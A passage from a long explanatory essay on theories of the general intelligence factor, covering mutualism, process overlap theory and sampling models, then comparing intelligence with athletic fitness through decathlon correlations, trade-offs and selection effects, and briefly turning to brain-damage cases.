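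dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ(xᵢ/Kᵢ) × Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, summed over every other ability j

Here xᵢ is the level of the ability, and dxᵢ/dt is its rate of change. Kᵢ is the limit the ability would reach without help, which van der Maas and colleagues attribute mainly to biological constraints, such as the size of the neural system involved. The growth rate aᵢ determines how quickly the ability gets there. The part before the plus sign describes growth without help, which starts slowly, speeds up, and stops when xᵢ reaches Kᵢ.

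The part after the plus sign is the help from other abilities. Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps ability i. In the basic model, these strengths are the same for everyone, while limits and growth rates differ from person to person. Growth stops when:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

So each ability ends up at its own limit plus the amount the other abilities add. Its growth rate and starting level do not affect this final level.

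Suppose there are two abilities, reasoning and vocabulary. Each would reach a limit of 3 on its own, but each also gains half of the other's level. Both end at 6, because 6 = 3 + 0.5 × 6. If a girl's limit for reasoning is 4 instead, her reasoning ends at about 7.3 and her vocabulary at about 6.7, even though her limit for vocabulary is still 3. If the two limits vary equally and independently across many children, the final levels of the two abilities will correlate at 0.8.

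### What the simulations produced

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each and compared three cases.

| | Limits across abilities | Strength of help | Correlations between abilities | Factors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help or common cause | Unrelated | 0 | About 0 | None |
| Common cause | Correlated at 0.5 | 0 | About 0.5 | One |
| Mutualism | Unrelated | 0.05 | About 0.5 | One |

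Factor analysis gave almost the same result for mutualism as for a common cause. But in the mutualism simulation, no single quantity makes some people more able than others. One person may do well because of high limits for memory, another because of high limits for language, and a third because none of their limits is especially low.

The result was much the same when the strengths varied and about 5 per cent of them were negative. A negative strength means one ability holds another back, as when someone spends so much time on chess that she neglects other skills. In another simulation, the 16 abilities were divided into four groups, and each ability helped others in its own group more (0.08) than those in other groups (0.02). This produced four group factors with a general factor above them, much like Carroll's hierarchy.

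The basic model is very sensitive to how much the abilities help one another. We can calculate this from the equation for final levels by assuming 16 abilities that have an average limit of 3 and help one another equally.

| Strength of help | Average final level | Correlation between abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.025 | 4.8 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 0.51 |
| 0.065 | 120 | 0.99 |

When the strength of the help between abilities is 0.05, an average ability gets three quarters of its final level from the other abilities. Halving the strength nearly removes the correlations, and at about 0.067 or more the abilities grow forever. This version matches real test scores only if the strength is close to 0.05, and nothing in the model explains why it would be. A different growth equation might be less sensitive to the strength. Van der Maas and colleagues say the explanation depends on abilities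 helping one another, not on the exact equation.

They also found that one ability had the highest correlation with the general factor both in a simulation where it strongly helped all the others and in one where all the others strongly helped it. So a near-perfect correlation between reasoning and the general factor would not show that reasoning is the source of the other abilities, because it might be the one that benefits most from them.

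Mutualism explains the effects of brain damage better than sampling does. A child may need short-term memory to learn a skill but not to use the skill once it has become automatic. If her short-term memory is damaged in adulthood, she may keep the skill, even though short-term memory and the skill correlate across people.

### Shared control processes

Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, return to the idea that tests overlap, but they specify which processes the tests share. Every test requires some processes specific to its content, such as retrieving word meanings or mentally rotating shapes. Tests also require control processes, called executive processes, such as updating the information held in mind, suppressing a distracting response and switching between tasks. Many kinds of test need these executive processes, so they make up most of what a verbal test and a spatial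 test have in common.

Thomson's model has no such division, because every bond in it has the same chance of contributing to a test question (*Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*).

The control processes also act as a bottleneck, according to *How Executive Processes Explain the Overlap*. In Thomson's model, scores are sums, so plenty of one bond makes up for a lack of another, but a bottleneck does not allow this. Suppose a boy can solve a puzzle only if he keeps track of the rules and pictures the shapes correctly. He keeps track of the rules half the time and pictures the shapes correctly nine times out of ten. If these are independent, he solves 45 per cent of these puzzles. Perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 50 per cent, but keeping track of the rules nine times out of ten would raise it to 81 per cent.

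The same weakness would hold him back on verbal and numerical puzzles, so poor control may be one reason scores correlate more strongly among low scorers. The theory can also explain why fluid reasoning correlates so closely with the general factor, since unfamiliar problems require a lot of control.

Kovacs and Conway agree with Jensen that g is not a process inside one person. If John is better than most people at a vocabulary test, he is probably also better than most at rotating shapes, but this does not show that he used the same general ability for both.

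*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* describes g in process overlap theory as a consequence of test performance, not a cause of it. In this respect, g is like the social status score in the earlier example.

### Telling the explanations apart

All these explanations lead us to expect positive correlations, but they differ in what else we should find.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
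|---|---|
| A single common cause | One property of individuals that accounts for nearly all of the general factor |
| Sampling | No correlation between tests pure enough to measure separate bonds |
| Mutualism | Weak correlations in infancy, and faster growth in one ability among people who are already good at another |
| Process overlap | A few control processes that account for most of the correlation between very different tests |

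Sampling theory's prediction is hard to check because nobody has a pure test of a single bond. But the prediction does distinguish sampling from mutualism, in which the abilities themselves have become correlated by adulthood and would stay correlated however purely we measured them.

Van der Maas and colleagues say the best way to refute mutualism would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with g. Researchers have proposed processing speed, short-term memory, brain size and several other candidates, but as of 2006 none was generally accepted as the single cause of g.

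*In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021) looked for the shared control processes by reanalysing an earlier study in which people had to suppress responses, switch between tasks and remove outdated information from memory. General factors reflecting processing speed correlated moderately with performance on reasoning tests. This is ambiguous evidence for process overlap theory, because speed is closer to the common cause that Jensen had in mind than to a set of control processes. Kovacs and Conway think attention explains much of the link between speed and intelligence, but showing this would require separating attention from speed.

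### Growth in vocabulary and reasoning

Some studies have tested mutualism more directly. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017), Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues gave 785 people aged 14 to 25 a vocabulary test, which asked them to define words, and a reasoning test, which asked them to complete patterns of shapes. They retested 566 of them about a year and a half later.

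They compared three models of how the scores changed. In the g-factor model, a change in general ability affects both scores, and reasoning and vocabulary don't help each other. In the investment model, which is based on a theory of Cattell's, people use their reasoning to acquire knowledge, so reasoning helps vocabulary but vocabulary doesn't help reasoning. In the mutualism model, each helps the other.

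| Model | Help between abilities | Misfit to the data |
|---|---|---|
| g factor | None | 0.107 |
| Investment | Reasoning helps vocabulary | 0.099 |
| Mutualism | Each helps the other | 0.000 |

On this measure of misfit, a value below 0.05 is good and a value above 0.08 is unacceptable. All three models did well on another common measure, but the mutualism model fitted best even after a penalty for its extra complexity. By one calculation, it was about 20 million times more likely than either rival to be the best of the three. People who were better at either vocabulary or reasoning gained more in the other.

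This could happen without either ability helping the other. Suppose two students get the same reasoning score, but one has a much better vocabulary. If one general ability affects performance on both tests, the student with the better vocabulary probably has more of it and was unlucky on the reasoning test. She will probably do better next time, which will look as if her vocabulary had helped her reasoning. The g-factor model should allow for this kind of bad luck, because it treats the tests as imperfect measures of g, yet it still fitted the data worse. But with only two tests, there is very little for a general factor to summarise, and a defender of g could fairly ask for the models to be compared on ten tests.

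The improvement was also small. Average reasoning scores rose from 29.0 to 29.6 and average vocabulary scores from 58.6 to 59.0. Abilities are already correlated well before age 14, so a study of this age group cannot show how the correlations arose.

Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, met part of this objection by testing 227 children, aged six to eight, on three occasions. They found the same mutual benefit. They also simulated data sets of similar size and found that the method would almost certainly have detected one of the rival models if it had been true. This makes it unlikely that the method simply favours mutualism.

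These results are the best evidence so far for any alternative to a common cause. But they come from studies that observed children without trying to change their vocabularies, so something else, such as a good school, might have improved both abilities at different times. An experiment that improved one ability and then measured growth in the other would be better evidence.

### Gignac's criticisms of mutualism

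If abilities start out uncorrelated and become correlated because each helps the others develop, the general factor should get stronger during childhood. In *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, Gignac (2014) looked for this change in data from 5,200 people aged two and a half to 90. The factor became slightly stronger up to the age of about ten, but much, and perhaps all, of the increase occurred because children of different ages had taken different numbers of subtests. He concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, though he acknowledged important limitations.

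One possible answer is that the correlations form before the age of two and a half. Van der Maas and colleagues cite a study of infants aged seven and 12 months whose test scores correlated much less than those of older children. In their simulations, the general factor reached its full strength very early when they raised the strength of help from 0.05 to 0.065. But the table of strengths shows that abilities eventually correlate at 0.99 with this setting. Measurement error would lower the correlation between test scores, but to nowhere near 0.5 on reasonably accurate tests. So with equal help between all abilities, the model has trouble explaining why the factor is already strong in small children but no stronger in adults. A version with unequal help might do better.

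Mutualism also fits Nancy Bayley's 1949 finding that children's scores in their first three years had almost no correlation with their scores at 18. The model predicts something like this because the final level of an ability does not depend on its starting level or growth rate. But the finding is weak evidence for mutualism, because the same growth equation makes the same prediction if we replace mutual help with a common cause.

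In 2016 Gignac criticised mutualism again. According to Kievit and colleagues, he argued that what the broad abilities still share after we remove the general factor fits g theory better than mutualism. A reply in the same journal, *Comment on “Residual group-level factor associations”* (2016), used simulations to show that his main premise was wrong. The original mutualism simulation suggests how this could be, because in it every ability helped every other and yet a single factor accounted for all the correlations. Abilities may therefore have helped one another even if they share little once we remove the general factor.

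### Whether a possible explanation is a good one

Defenders of g can object that showing how a general factor could arise without a general ability is not evidence that it does. When many things go together, a common cause is often the natural explanation, even if a model shows how they could go together without one. If fifty guests at a wedding get food poisoning, each of them might have eaten something bad at home that morning, but we would suspect the food served at the wedding.

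This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that Thomson's mathematics refuted Spearman, but it doesn't make the correlations evidence for g over the alternatives. If two explanations predict the same correlations, we have to choose between them for some other reason. We suspect the fish because we know that wedding guests usually eat the same dishes and that bad fish makes people ill, but nobody has yet identified the equivalent for g.

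Simplicity might be a reason to prefer a common cause. A common cause needs one quantity per person, while mutualism with 16 abilities could need 240 numbers, because each ability may help the 15 others to a different degree. A model with that many adjustable numbers can fit almost anything. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that using the same number throughout is enough to produce the correlations, and that experiments could determine other values. They add that g theory is simple partly because it doesn't specify what g is. That is fair, but a theory can be right that a cause exists before anyone knows what the cause is, as Mendel was about genes.

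The evidence that abilities help one another is also separate from the correlations. A child who can read learns words from books, and a child who knows more words finds reading easier. The evidence that tests overlap is separate too, since any test with written instructions requires people to understand and remember them. We do not know how much of the correlation each process explains. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that a full explanation may need mutual help and overlap between tests, as well as some processes that matter much more than others.

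### General ability under another name

In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) defends Spearman against Thomson. He notes that Thomson said he was not committed to his model as an accurate description of how the mind physically works, and argues that the model only restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point.

Tredoux is right that Thomson's and Spearman's theories are mathematically close, since the total of a person's bonds corresponds to Spearman's factor. But the two theories predict different effects from an intervention. Suppose training strengthens 100 bonds that a vocabulary test uses and a spatial test does not. In Thomson's model, the trainees' total goes up and their vocabulary scores improve, but their spatial scores stay the same. If the total were a common cause, raising it would improve both.

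Process overlap theory is much closer to a theory of general ability. According to the theory, a few control processes affect performance on most mental tests, and many people would call good control a general ability. That is reasonable as long as they remember that good control consists of several processes, and that a person may be better at some than at others. If updating, suppressing and switching all turned out to depend on one underlying process, the theory would be hard to distinguish from a moderate version of g.

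Even then, control would not be a single essential quality, because a bottleneck limits the other processes but cannot replace them. For example, someone with perfect control who knows no Portuguese cannot follow a conversation in Portuguese.

Whether mutualism allows for a general ability depends on what we mean by the term. An adult whose abilities have helped one another develop for twenty years may be good at nearly everything she tries, and it would be odd to deny that she is generally able. Van der Maas and colleagues are willing to call this general intelligence, provided that nobody takes it to be a single process or capacity.

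## Athletic fitness as a comparison

An adult who is good at nearly every mental task is like someone who runs, swims and throws better than most people her age. We call the athletic person fit without supposing that she contains a quantity of fitness that produces these abilities. Several writers have compared intelligence with fitness or strength for this reason, and we can check the comparison against data collected by sports scientists.

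### Fitness, strength and football

Chollet suggests measuring fitness rigorously by giving people tests as different as a sprint, a marathon, a swim, sit-ups and throwing a basketball. He expects all the scores to correlate, so that factor analysis would produce a "physical g factor". Below it would be narrower abilities, one of them perhaps due to lung capacity. Experts would disagree about how to classify these, for example about whether being tall and lean is an ability or height is a separate factor. He doesn't think fitness reduces to any one trait, such as age or muscle mass.

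A physical g factor would not mean that a very fit person could do any physical task. Chollet says, as a caricature, that human bodies evolved for running on the East African savanna. They can also play basketball, swim across lakes and climb Everest, but they are no use on Venus or in the atmosphere of Jupiter. He thinks minds are likewise broad but not universal.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander uses strength to answer people who say that talk of intelligence assumes some mysterious essence. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs, and he gives ordinary reasons for this, none of which is strength itself. Ageing weakens all muscles, testosterone makes them all grow, and bodybuilders train them all. He argues that intelligence is a useful concept in the same way, basing this partly on the correlations given earlier, 0.76 for grip strength in the two hands and 0.72 for scores on the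 two parts of the SAT.

I would not rely much on those two numbers, because a correlation depends on the people tested as well as on the two tests. The SAT figure comes from people who take a college admission test, who are more alike in age and schooling than the general public. Squeezing with the left hand is also almost the same task as squeezing with the right, so 0.76 is probably high for two tests of strength. A correlation between grip and jumping would be a fairer comparison.

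In one reply to Alexander, a hypothetical "football quotient" adds up a player's dribbling, shooting and other skills. It would be a decent guide to who plays well, and might even help to pick basketball players. But a tall player who heads the ball well could have the same quotient as a fast one, and the quotient might not suit goalkeepers at all. The reply then adds a written exam on the rules. Among adults, exam scores probably correlate with playing well, because people who play learn the rules. A language model could pass the exam without being able to kick a ball, and a trained monkey might be able to kick a ball but fail the exam. The correlation holds among people partly because they are all built in much the same way.

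*There is no such thing as strength*, a parody on GreaterWrong, applies arguments used against intelligence to strength. It says that nobody can define strength exactly, because lifting, throwing and balancing on a tightrope all require it, and that some people run well but lift badly. It adds that even the narrower term "arm strength" doesn't work, because someone may be good at arm-wrestling and poor at lifting. The author explained in the comments that each argument has some truth in it, but that none would show that strength is an incoherent notion, even if it were.

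That seems right, but some readers accepted many of the parody's claims about strength. One agreed that a "Strength Quotient" would throw away information. Another pointed out that huge male powerlifters often do worse than tiny female weightlifters at the snatch, in which the lifter raises a barbell overhead in one movement, and which most powerlifters never practise. Commenters thought, though, that a single scale of strength works quite well for the general population. The parody is therefore a good argument against abolishing the word "intelligence", but not against keeping the word while denying that it names a single quality.

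### Flynn's decathlon

In *Beyond the Flynn Effect*, Flynn uses the decathlon, a contest of four runs, three jumps and three throws, to explain how scores could rise steeply on one mental test and hardly at all on another when the two tests correlate. He supposes that the 100 metres, the hurdles and the high jump all correlate strongly with a general athletic factor, and that the public then becomes obsessed with the 100 metres. Over 30 years in this example, average performance rises by one standard deviation (a measure of spread, equal to 15 points on an IQ scale) in the 100 metres, by half as much in the hurdles and not at all in the high jump.

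If we did a factor analysis at the end of the 30 years, we would find much the same general factor as before, because good athletes would still beat average ones in all ten events. We could not have predicted from the factor that the events could improve separately.

Performance in two athletic events can be closely correlated across people even though getting better at one does little for the other. Speed helps a hurdler between the hurdles, but he also has to take the same number of steps each time and jump off the same foot. A high jumper who runs at the bar as fast as he can will not be able to turn his forward motion into lift. Flynn gives a musical example in Cato Unbound's *Shattering Intelligence*. Anyone who plays the piano better than he does would probably play the organ better too, but skills could improve on one instrument and not on the other.

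Gottfredson replied in *Shattering Logic to Explain the Flynn Effect* (Cato Unbound, 2007) that averages do not affect correlations. If everyone gained ten pounds, taller people would still tend to be heavier. She concluded that uneven gains cannot have "shattered" g. She is right about the arithmetic, but Flynn's example already allows for it, since his athletic factor remains intact over the 30 years. They disagree about how much it matters that the parts can change separately.

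Gottfredson also complains that he argues mostly by analogy, usually from sport. The figures in his decathlon example are invented. They are enough to show that correlated skills can improve separately, but not that mental skills did so for similar reasons. Gottfredson's own view of g is fairly modest. She says it is unitary only at the level of psychology and behaviour, and that researchers are looking into its "multiple roots in genes and environments". Athletic fitness could also be described as a single property at the level of behaviour, with many genetic and environmental causes.

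### Thirty tests on naval recruits

Chollet predicted a physical g factor, but researchers had looked for something like it long before. For *The Dimensions of Physical Fitness* (1961), Fleishman, Kremer and Shoup gave 30 tests to 201 recruits at a US Navy training centre in Illinois. The recruits did chin-ups, push-ups and sit-ups, squeezed a device that measures grip, climbed a rope, threw a softball and a medicine ball, jumped, and sprinted 10 and 50 yards. Testing each group took about seven and a half hours over three sessions.

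Fleishman and colleagues concluded that there was no general factor of strength or athletic proficiency, since the correlations were "not uniformly high". They described the results with seven factors. The first, which they called dynamic strength, correlated most highly with tests in which a man moves or holds up his own body.

| Measure | Loading on the first factor |
|---|---|
| Chin-ups, as many as possible | 0.81 |
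| Push-ups, as many as possible | 0.74 |
| Hanging from a bar with bent arms | 0.73 |
| 50-yard dash | 0.44 |
| Standing broad jump | 0.35 |
| Body weight | −0.43 |

The lack of "uniformly high" correlations between physical tests is weaker evidence against a physical g than it may seem, because correlations between mental tests are not uniformly high either. In Spearman's table they ran from 0.40 to 0.83, and he took that as evidence for a general factor.

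The results also depend on the method of analysis, because many different sets of factors can describe the same correlations, just as we can describe a place on a map by its distance north and east or by its distance along two roads. Fleishman and colleagues used a method that seeks factors unrelated to one another, each with high loadings for a few tests and low ones for the rest. If there is a general factor, this method divides it among the separate ones. The sprint and the broad jump both have moderate loadings on a factor that is mostly about arms, so there may have been a general factor that the method did not show.

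The recruits were also unusually alike. All were in the sixth week of the same basic training, and their average age was 18, so differences in age and recent exercise could hardly have produced any correlations. The researchers had also "purified" the tests, for example by having the men jump with their hands at their sides so that the test would measure their legs and not their arms. Tests that share fewer movements should correlate less, as they would in Thomson's model.

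Later researchers disagreed about the number of factors in fitness, much as Spearman and Thurstone had disagreed about intelligence. An earlier review by Fleishman and a colleague had listed 14, while Joyce Hogan needed only three in 1991. Another group, working for the US Navy, found that a single dimension of general strength was enough, as a first approximation, to predict how well men and women did physical jobs.

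### Skills that hardly correlate

Athletic ability includes motor skills as well as strength and endurance. Franklin Henry, who studied these skills at the University of California, Berkeley, argued from the late 1950s that they are highly specific to the task. In his experiments, how quickly people began to move after a signal was almost unrelated to how fast they then moved. If he was right, there is no general ability to move well, and a "natural athlete" is someone who happens to have many separate skills or has practised a lot of sports.

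Balance is a good test of whether athletic fitness is one property or many, because it sounds like a single ability. *What is Trained Develops! Theoretical Perspective on Skill Learning* describes a study by Drowatzky and Zuccato, who found correlations of only 0.03 to 0.31 between six balance exercises. In later research, two groups of young adults who practised various balance tasks improved only at those tasks.

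Sigmundsson, Newell and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of the Specificity of Motor Skills Hypothesis*, gave 80 children aged seven and eight two sets of motor tests, one with eight tasks and the other with four. Single tasks mostly correlated weakly, but children's total scores on the two sets correlated at 0.46. Totals from sets of these sizes will correlate at 0.46 even if every pair of tasks correlates at only about 0.13. Totals from different mental test batteries agree so closely for the same reason. A physical education teacher could therefore identify a child who is good at movement in general without being able to say whether that child can balance on one leg.

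*High intra-task and low inter-task correlations of motor skills in humans* suggests that the low correlations between tasks are not just due to careless measurement, because people performed consistently within each task.

Different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, well above the figures for balance tests. Part of the gap may come from comparing short single tasks with full-length tests, and *What is Trained Develops! Theoretical Perspective on Skill Learning* reports a correlation of only 0.27 between mathematical tasks among ten-year-olds. But Gottfredson points out that personnel psychologists once had a specificity theory of their own, in which verbal tests would predict reading but not mathematics, and that research refuted it decades ago. If anything, then, mental abilities correlate more strongly with one another than motor skills do, and defenders of g can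 fairly use the comparison with sport to make that point.

### Correlations in the decathlon

We can check Flynn's guesses against decathlon results, because each athlete does the same ten events under standard conditions. *The Influence of the ACTN3 R577X Genotype on Performance*, a pilot study of Brazilian national-level decathletes, reports how results in the 100 metres correlate with results in other events.

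| Event | Correlation with the 100 metres |
|---|---|
| 400 metres | 0.76 |
| Long jump | 0.73 |
| 110-metre hurdles | 0.63 |
| High jump | 0.53 |
| 1500 metres | 0.46 |
| Pole vault | 0.43 |
| Shot put | 0.38 |

Flynn supposed that sprinting would be about as closely related to the high jump as to the hurdles, and 0.53 and 0.63 are not far apart. However, the significance levels suggest there were only 30 to 35 athletes, so each figure could easily be wrong by 0.2.

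Ashino, Ikuta and Kida (2023) analysed the results of a much larger sample, 807 students, in *Estimation of factors contributing to level differences in Japanese university decathlon athletes*. A single factor fitted the results badly, with a misfit of 0.12, while five factors reduced the misfit to 0.03. One factor covered the sprints, the hurdles and the long jump, another covered the high jump and the pole vault, and a third covered the shot put and the javelin. The discus and the 1500 metres each had a separate factor.

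That does not rule out a general factor above the five, any more than Thurstone's seven abilities ruled out g. Sprinting and vertical jumping correlated at 0.46, and the discus factor correlated at 0.65 with the other throws. But endurance was only weakly related to the others, correlating at 0.28 with sprinting and between −0.14 and 0.14 with throwing and vertical jumping. I don't know of a mental ability so weakly related to the rest, though musical ability comes closest in some studies.

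The groups of events also change from one set of athletes to the next. Linden's analysis of 139 Olympic decathletes, cited by Ashino and colleagues, produced four factors: running speed, endurance, arm strength and leg strength. In a study by Cox and Dunn, summarised in *Predicting high‐performance decathlon career best*, the pole vault was grouped with the throws and the high jump with the 1500 metres. Technique may explain some of this. Ashino and colleagues think the discus stood apart because most Japanese decathletes put the shot with a straight glide across the circle, while many foreign athletes spin as they would for the discus. Two events can therefore become more alike because people start doing them in a similar way.

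### What fit people have in common

Age alone can produce a large correlation. Suppose two physical skills are uncorrelated among 20-year-olds and among 70-year-olds, but the younger group is better at both by two standard deviations on average. If we test equal numbers from each group and pool the results, the two skills will correlate at 0.5. Illness and inactivity work the same way. So the physical g factor will be larger in a town than in a naval training centre, and we could increase it further by testing more elderly people.

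Intelligence tests compare people with others of their own age, so age does not produce g in this way, but differences in health or schooling still might.

Oxygen uptake is a shared cause of a single person's performance in different endurance activities. Muscles need oxygen for any effort that lasts more than a minute or two, and the body can take up only a limited amount. Walking at 3.5 miles an hour uses about 20 millilitres per minute for each kilogram of body weight, which is a third of the maximum for someone whose limit is 60 and nearly half for someone whose limit is 45. The first person will find it easier to keep going whether she is hiking, swimming or cycling.

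Oxygen uptake is a common cause in the full sense, but it combines two quantities. It is the amount of blood the heart pumps each minute multiplied by the amount of oxygen the body takes from each litre. One runner's heart may pump 20 litres a minute while her muscles take 150 millilitres of oxygen from each, which makes 3,000 millilitres a minute. Another's may pump 25 litres while her muscles take only 120 millilitres from each, for the same total. The two runners have the same limit for different reasons and would need different training to raise it. A higher limit would not help either of them much with the shot put.

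If somebody found the neural property that Jensen hoped for, we would have to ask the same questions about it. It might have parts, and it might hardly matter for some tasks.

### Trade-offs that good athletes hide

Van Damme and Wilson explain in *Human athletes and the evolution of vertebrate locomotor performance* that nobody can have both the greatest possible speed and the greatest possible endurance, because the two depend on opposite characteristics of muscle. Yet studies of animals generally find no relationship, or a positive one, between traits that we might expect to conflict in this way, and the Brazilian decathletes who were faster over 100 metres were also faster over 1500.

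Researchers who found the same puzzle in swimming cod suggested that some cod are simply good athletes and others bad ones, which describes the pattern without explaining it. *Performance trade-offs and ageing in the ‘world's greatest athletes’* (2017) offers a possible explanation, that differences in overall "quality" between individuals can mask a trade-off within each of them.

Sprinting and endurance can be positively correlated across people even if there is a strict trade-off between them. Let an athlete's sprinting be Q + T and her endurance be Q − T, where Q is her overall quality and T is the balance of her muscles between speed and stamina. Any change in T helps one event as much as it harms the other. If Q and T are unrelated across people, and Q has a variance of 4 and T a variance of 1, then the covariance of the two events is 4 − 1 = 3 and the variance of each is 4 + 1 = 5.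 Their correlation is therefore 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6.

In mental tests, as in athletics, a positive correlation between two abilities does not prove that they help each other, or even that they are compatible. Time spent on chess leaves less time for French, but people who are good at chess may still be better than average at French.

*Performance trade-offs and individual quality in decathletes* argues that an athlete's quality, Q, has both intrinsic components, which arise from the way bodily traits affect performance, and extrinsic ones. Biologists can therefore use a single Q in their equations without believing that it represents a single property of the athlete.

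In *Performance constraints in decathletes* (2002), Van Damme and colleagues looked for hidden trade-offs in world-class decathletes. After making a correction, they reported trade-offs between pairs of opposed abilities and between specialists and all-rounders. They concluded that excelling at one task may require being only average at all the others. *Determinants of success in the Olympic decathlon* (2005), a response to their work, gives the sample size as 600 and says that their argument relied on a negative correlation between an athlete's best performance in an event and overall performance.

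This kind of correction can itself produce negative correlations. If we compare athletes with the same total, anyone who is better in one event must be worse somewhere else. With ten events of equal spread, the average correlation between events would be −1/9, or about −0.11, even if no two of them conflicted physically. A slightly negative correlation between two arbitrary events after such a correction is therefore weak evidence of a trade-off. I would believe in a trade-off between sprinting and endurance mainly because we know how muscle works.

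### Why correlations shrink among the best

Most of these athletes had already been through considerable selection, which weakens correlations. Suppose sprinting and jumping scores correlate at 0.6 in the whole population, and we rescale both to a standard deviation of 1. A person's jumping score is then 0.6 times her sprinting score plus a part unrelated to sprinting. The unrelated part has a variance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

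Suppose a club now accepts only fast runners, and this halves the standard deviation of sprinting among its members. The part of jumping that follows sprinting will have a standard deviation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and so a variance of 0.09. The unrelated part still has its variance of 0.64. The correlation in the club is therefore:

0.3 ÷ √(0.09 + 0.64) = 0.35

Sprinting accounted for 36 per cent of the variance in jumping before the selection and accounts for about 12 per cent after it. Nobody's body has changed, and the same difference in speed between club members still goes with the same difference in jump height, on average. If scores follow a bell curve, a fairly mild selection is enough to cause this drop.

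| Who is in the group | Standard deviation of sprinting | Correlation with jumping |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 0.60 |
| The fastest quarter | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| The fastest one in 100 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| The fastest one in 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

Selecting people for overall ability has a bigger effect. In the model with Q and T, selecting by quality until its standard deviation halves reduces its variance from 4 to 1. The correlation between sprinting and endurance becomes (1 − 1) ÷ (1 + 1), which is zero, and stricter selection makes it negative. This is much closer to what happens in a decathlon, where athletes qualify by their total. The trade-off also exists before selection, but the larger differences in quality hide it.

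That explains why powerlifters and weightlifters look like evidence against general strength, while commenters who compare themselves with non-athletes see plenty of evidence for it. It also explains why the best person at one thing is rarely the best at another. With a correlation of 0.6, someone five standard deviations above average at sprinting will be about three above at jumping. Roughly one person in 3.5 million sprints that well. Since about one in 740 jumps that well, the best sprinter among 3.5 million people will have thousands of equals or betters at jumping.

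Michael Jordan was the best basketball player of his time and failed at professional baseball, but Macmillan's *What Is Intelligence?* points out that he was still better than 99.9 per cent of people at both. Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test. Alexander says this can seem surprisingly low for the best player on earth, or surprisingly high for someone selected only for his chess. If chess skill and IQ are moderately correlated, we should expect a champion's IQ to be well above average but less exceptional than his chess.

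Jensen (1998), in *The g Factor*, likewise says that the size of g depends partly on the group tested. For example, g will be weaker among students at a selective university than in the country as a whole. But selection cannot fully explain why mental tests correlate less among high scorers. If scores follow a bell curve, selecting low scorers would weaken correlations just as much, yet Detterman and Daniel found the strongest correlations in that group.

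### Where the comparison breaks down

The comparison is most useful for showing that some inferences are invalid. Performances can correlate, a total score can be useful, and one person can be plainly better than another, even when there is no single underlying property. Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* uses the example of playing centre field in baseball, which requires running, throwing, hitting with power and several other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than the blogger who wrote the piece, because they are better at every one of these skills.

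The comparison with athletic fitness fails to capture what minds do in new situations. Training can strengthen a body and adapt its muscles to long runs or heavy weights, but nobody grows gills by spending time under water. Learning can give a mind something much more like a new organ. Someone who learns to read, play chess or solve equations can do things she could not do before, none of which evolution specifically provided for. Chollet therefore takes a person's skill at chess as a sign of a more general ability to learn, whereas lifting a heavy weight is not evidence of a general ability to acquire muscles.

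His own examples of physical breadth rely on this ability. People need warm clothes, ropes and usually bottled oxygen to climb Everest, and they need parachutes to skydive. Even learning to swim is largely the brain learning to control limbs the swimmer already has. So human bodies can cope with far more than the savanna partly because of human minds.

A defender of general intelligence can therefore object that minds may have something bodies lack, a single general power of learning that produces the particular skills. The comparison would then leave out the thing in dispute. I think this is a good objection to treating fitness as proof that intelligence has no essence. It does not show that the power of learning is a single thing, but we cannot find out whether it is by studying hearts and muscles.

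A factor in fitness scores also cannot show what causes the one in mental scores. We know that fitness has many parts because physiologists can examine them separately. They can measure how much blood a heart pumps, look at muscle fibres under a microscope, and predict from the results who will run well. We could not have discovered the heart through a factor analysis of running times and throwing distances alone. Psychologists have been in roughly that position with test scores, and they have to examine the brain to find out what causes the factor.

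## Evidence from brains, genes and training

If one property of the brain caused the general factor, anything that changed that property would change all test scores in fixed proportions. Suppose vocabulary correlates with this common cause at 0.8 and memory for digits at 0.5. Raising the common cause by one standard deviation should then raise vocabulary by 0.8 of a standard deviation and memory for digits by 0.5, and a stroke that damages it should lower the two scores in the same ratio.

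If scores depend on many mechanisms, different influences should affect different sets of scores. It is more useful to look for influences on all the scores at once, and to ask how much of the difference between people they explain, than to look for an influence on only one. An influence that changes one score would not refute a common cause, since defenders of g agree that people also have specific skills.

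### Abilities lost and spared

In 1953 an American surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a young man with severe epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events, but his IQ was 112, slightly above the 104 reported before the operation. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men whose brain damage had left them unable to use grammar to tell who did what to whom in a sentence. They could still do subtraction, where order also matters, and work out sums containing brackets. Other patients lose the ability to do arithmetic but can still use language.

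Memory, language and arithmetic must therefore rely on at least partly separate mechanisms. Molaison's case also shows how much an IQ score can differ from intelligence under the working definition, since he needed care for the rest of his life. An intelligence test takes an hour or two and seldom requires people to remember anything for longer, whereas many unfamiliar situations last for days.

Separate mechanisms can still depend on something they share. Two lamps have separate bulbs, so one can break while the other keeps working, but a weak power supply will dim both.

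### Damage that lowers many scores at once

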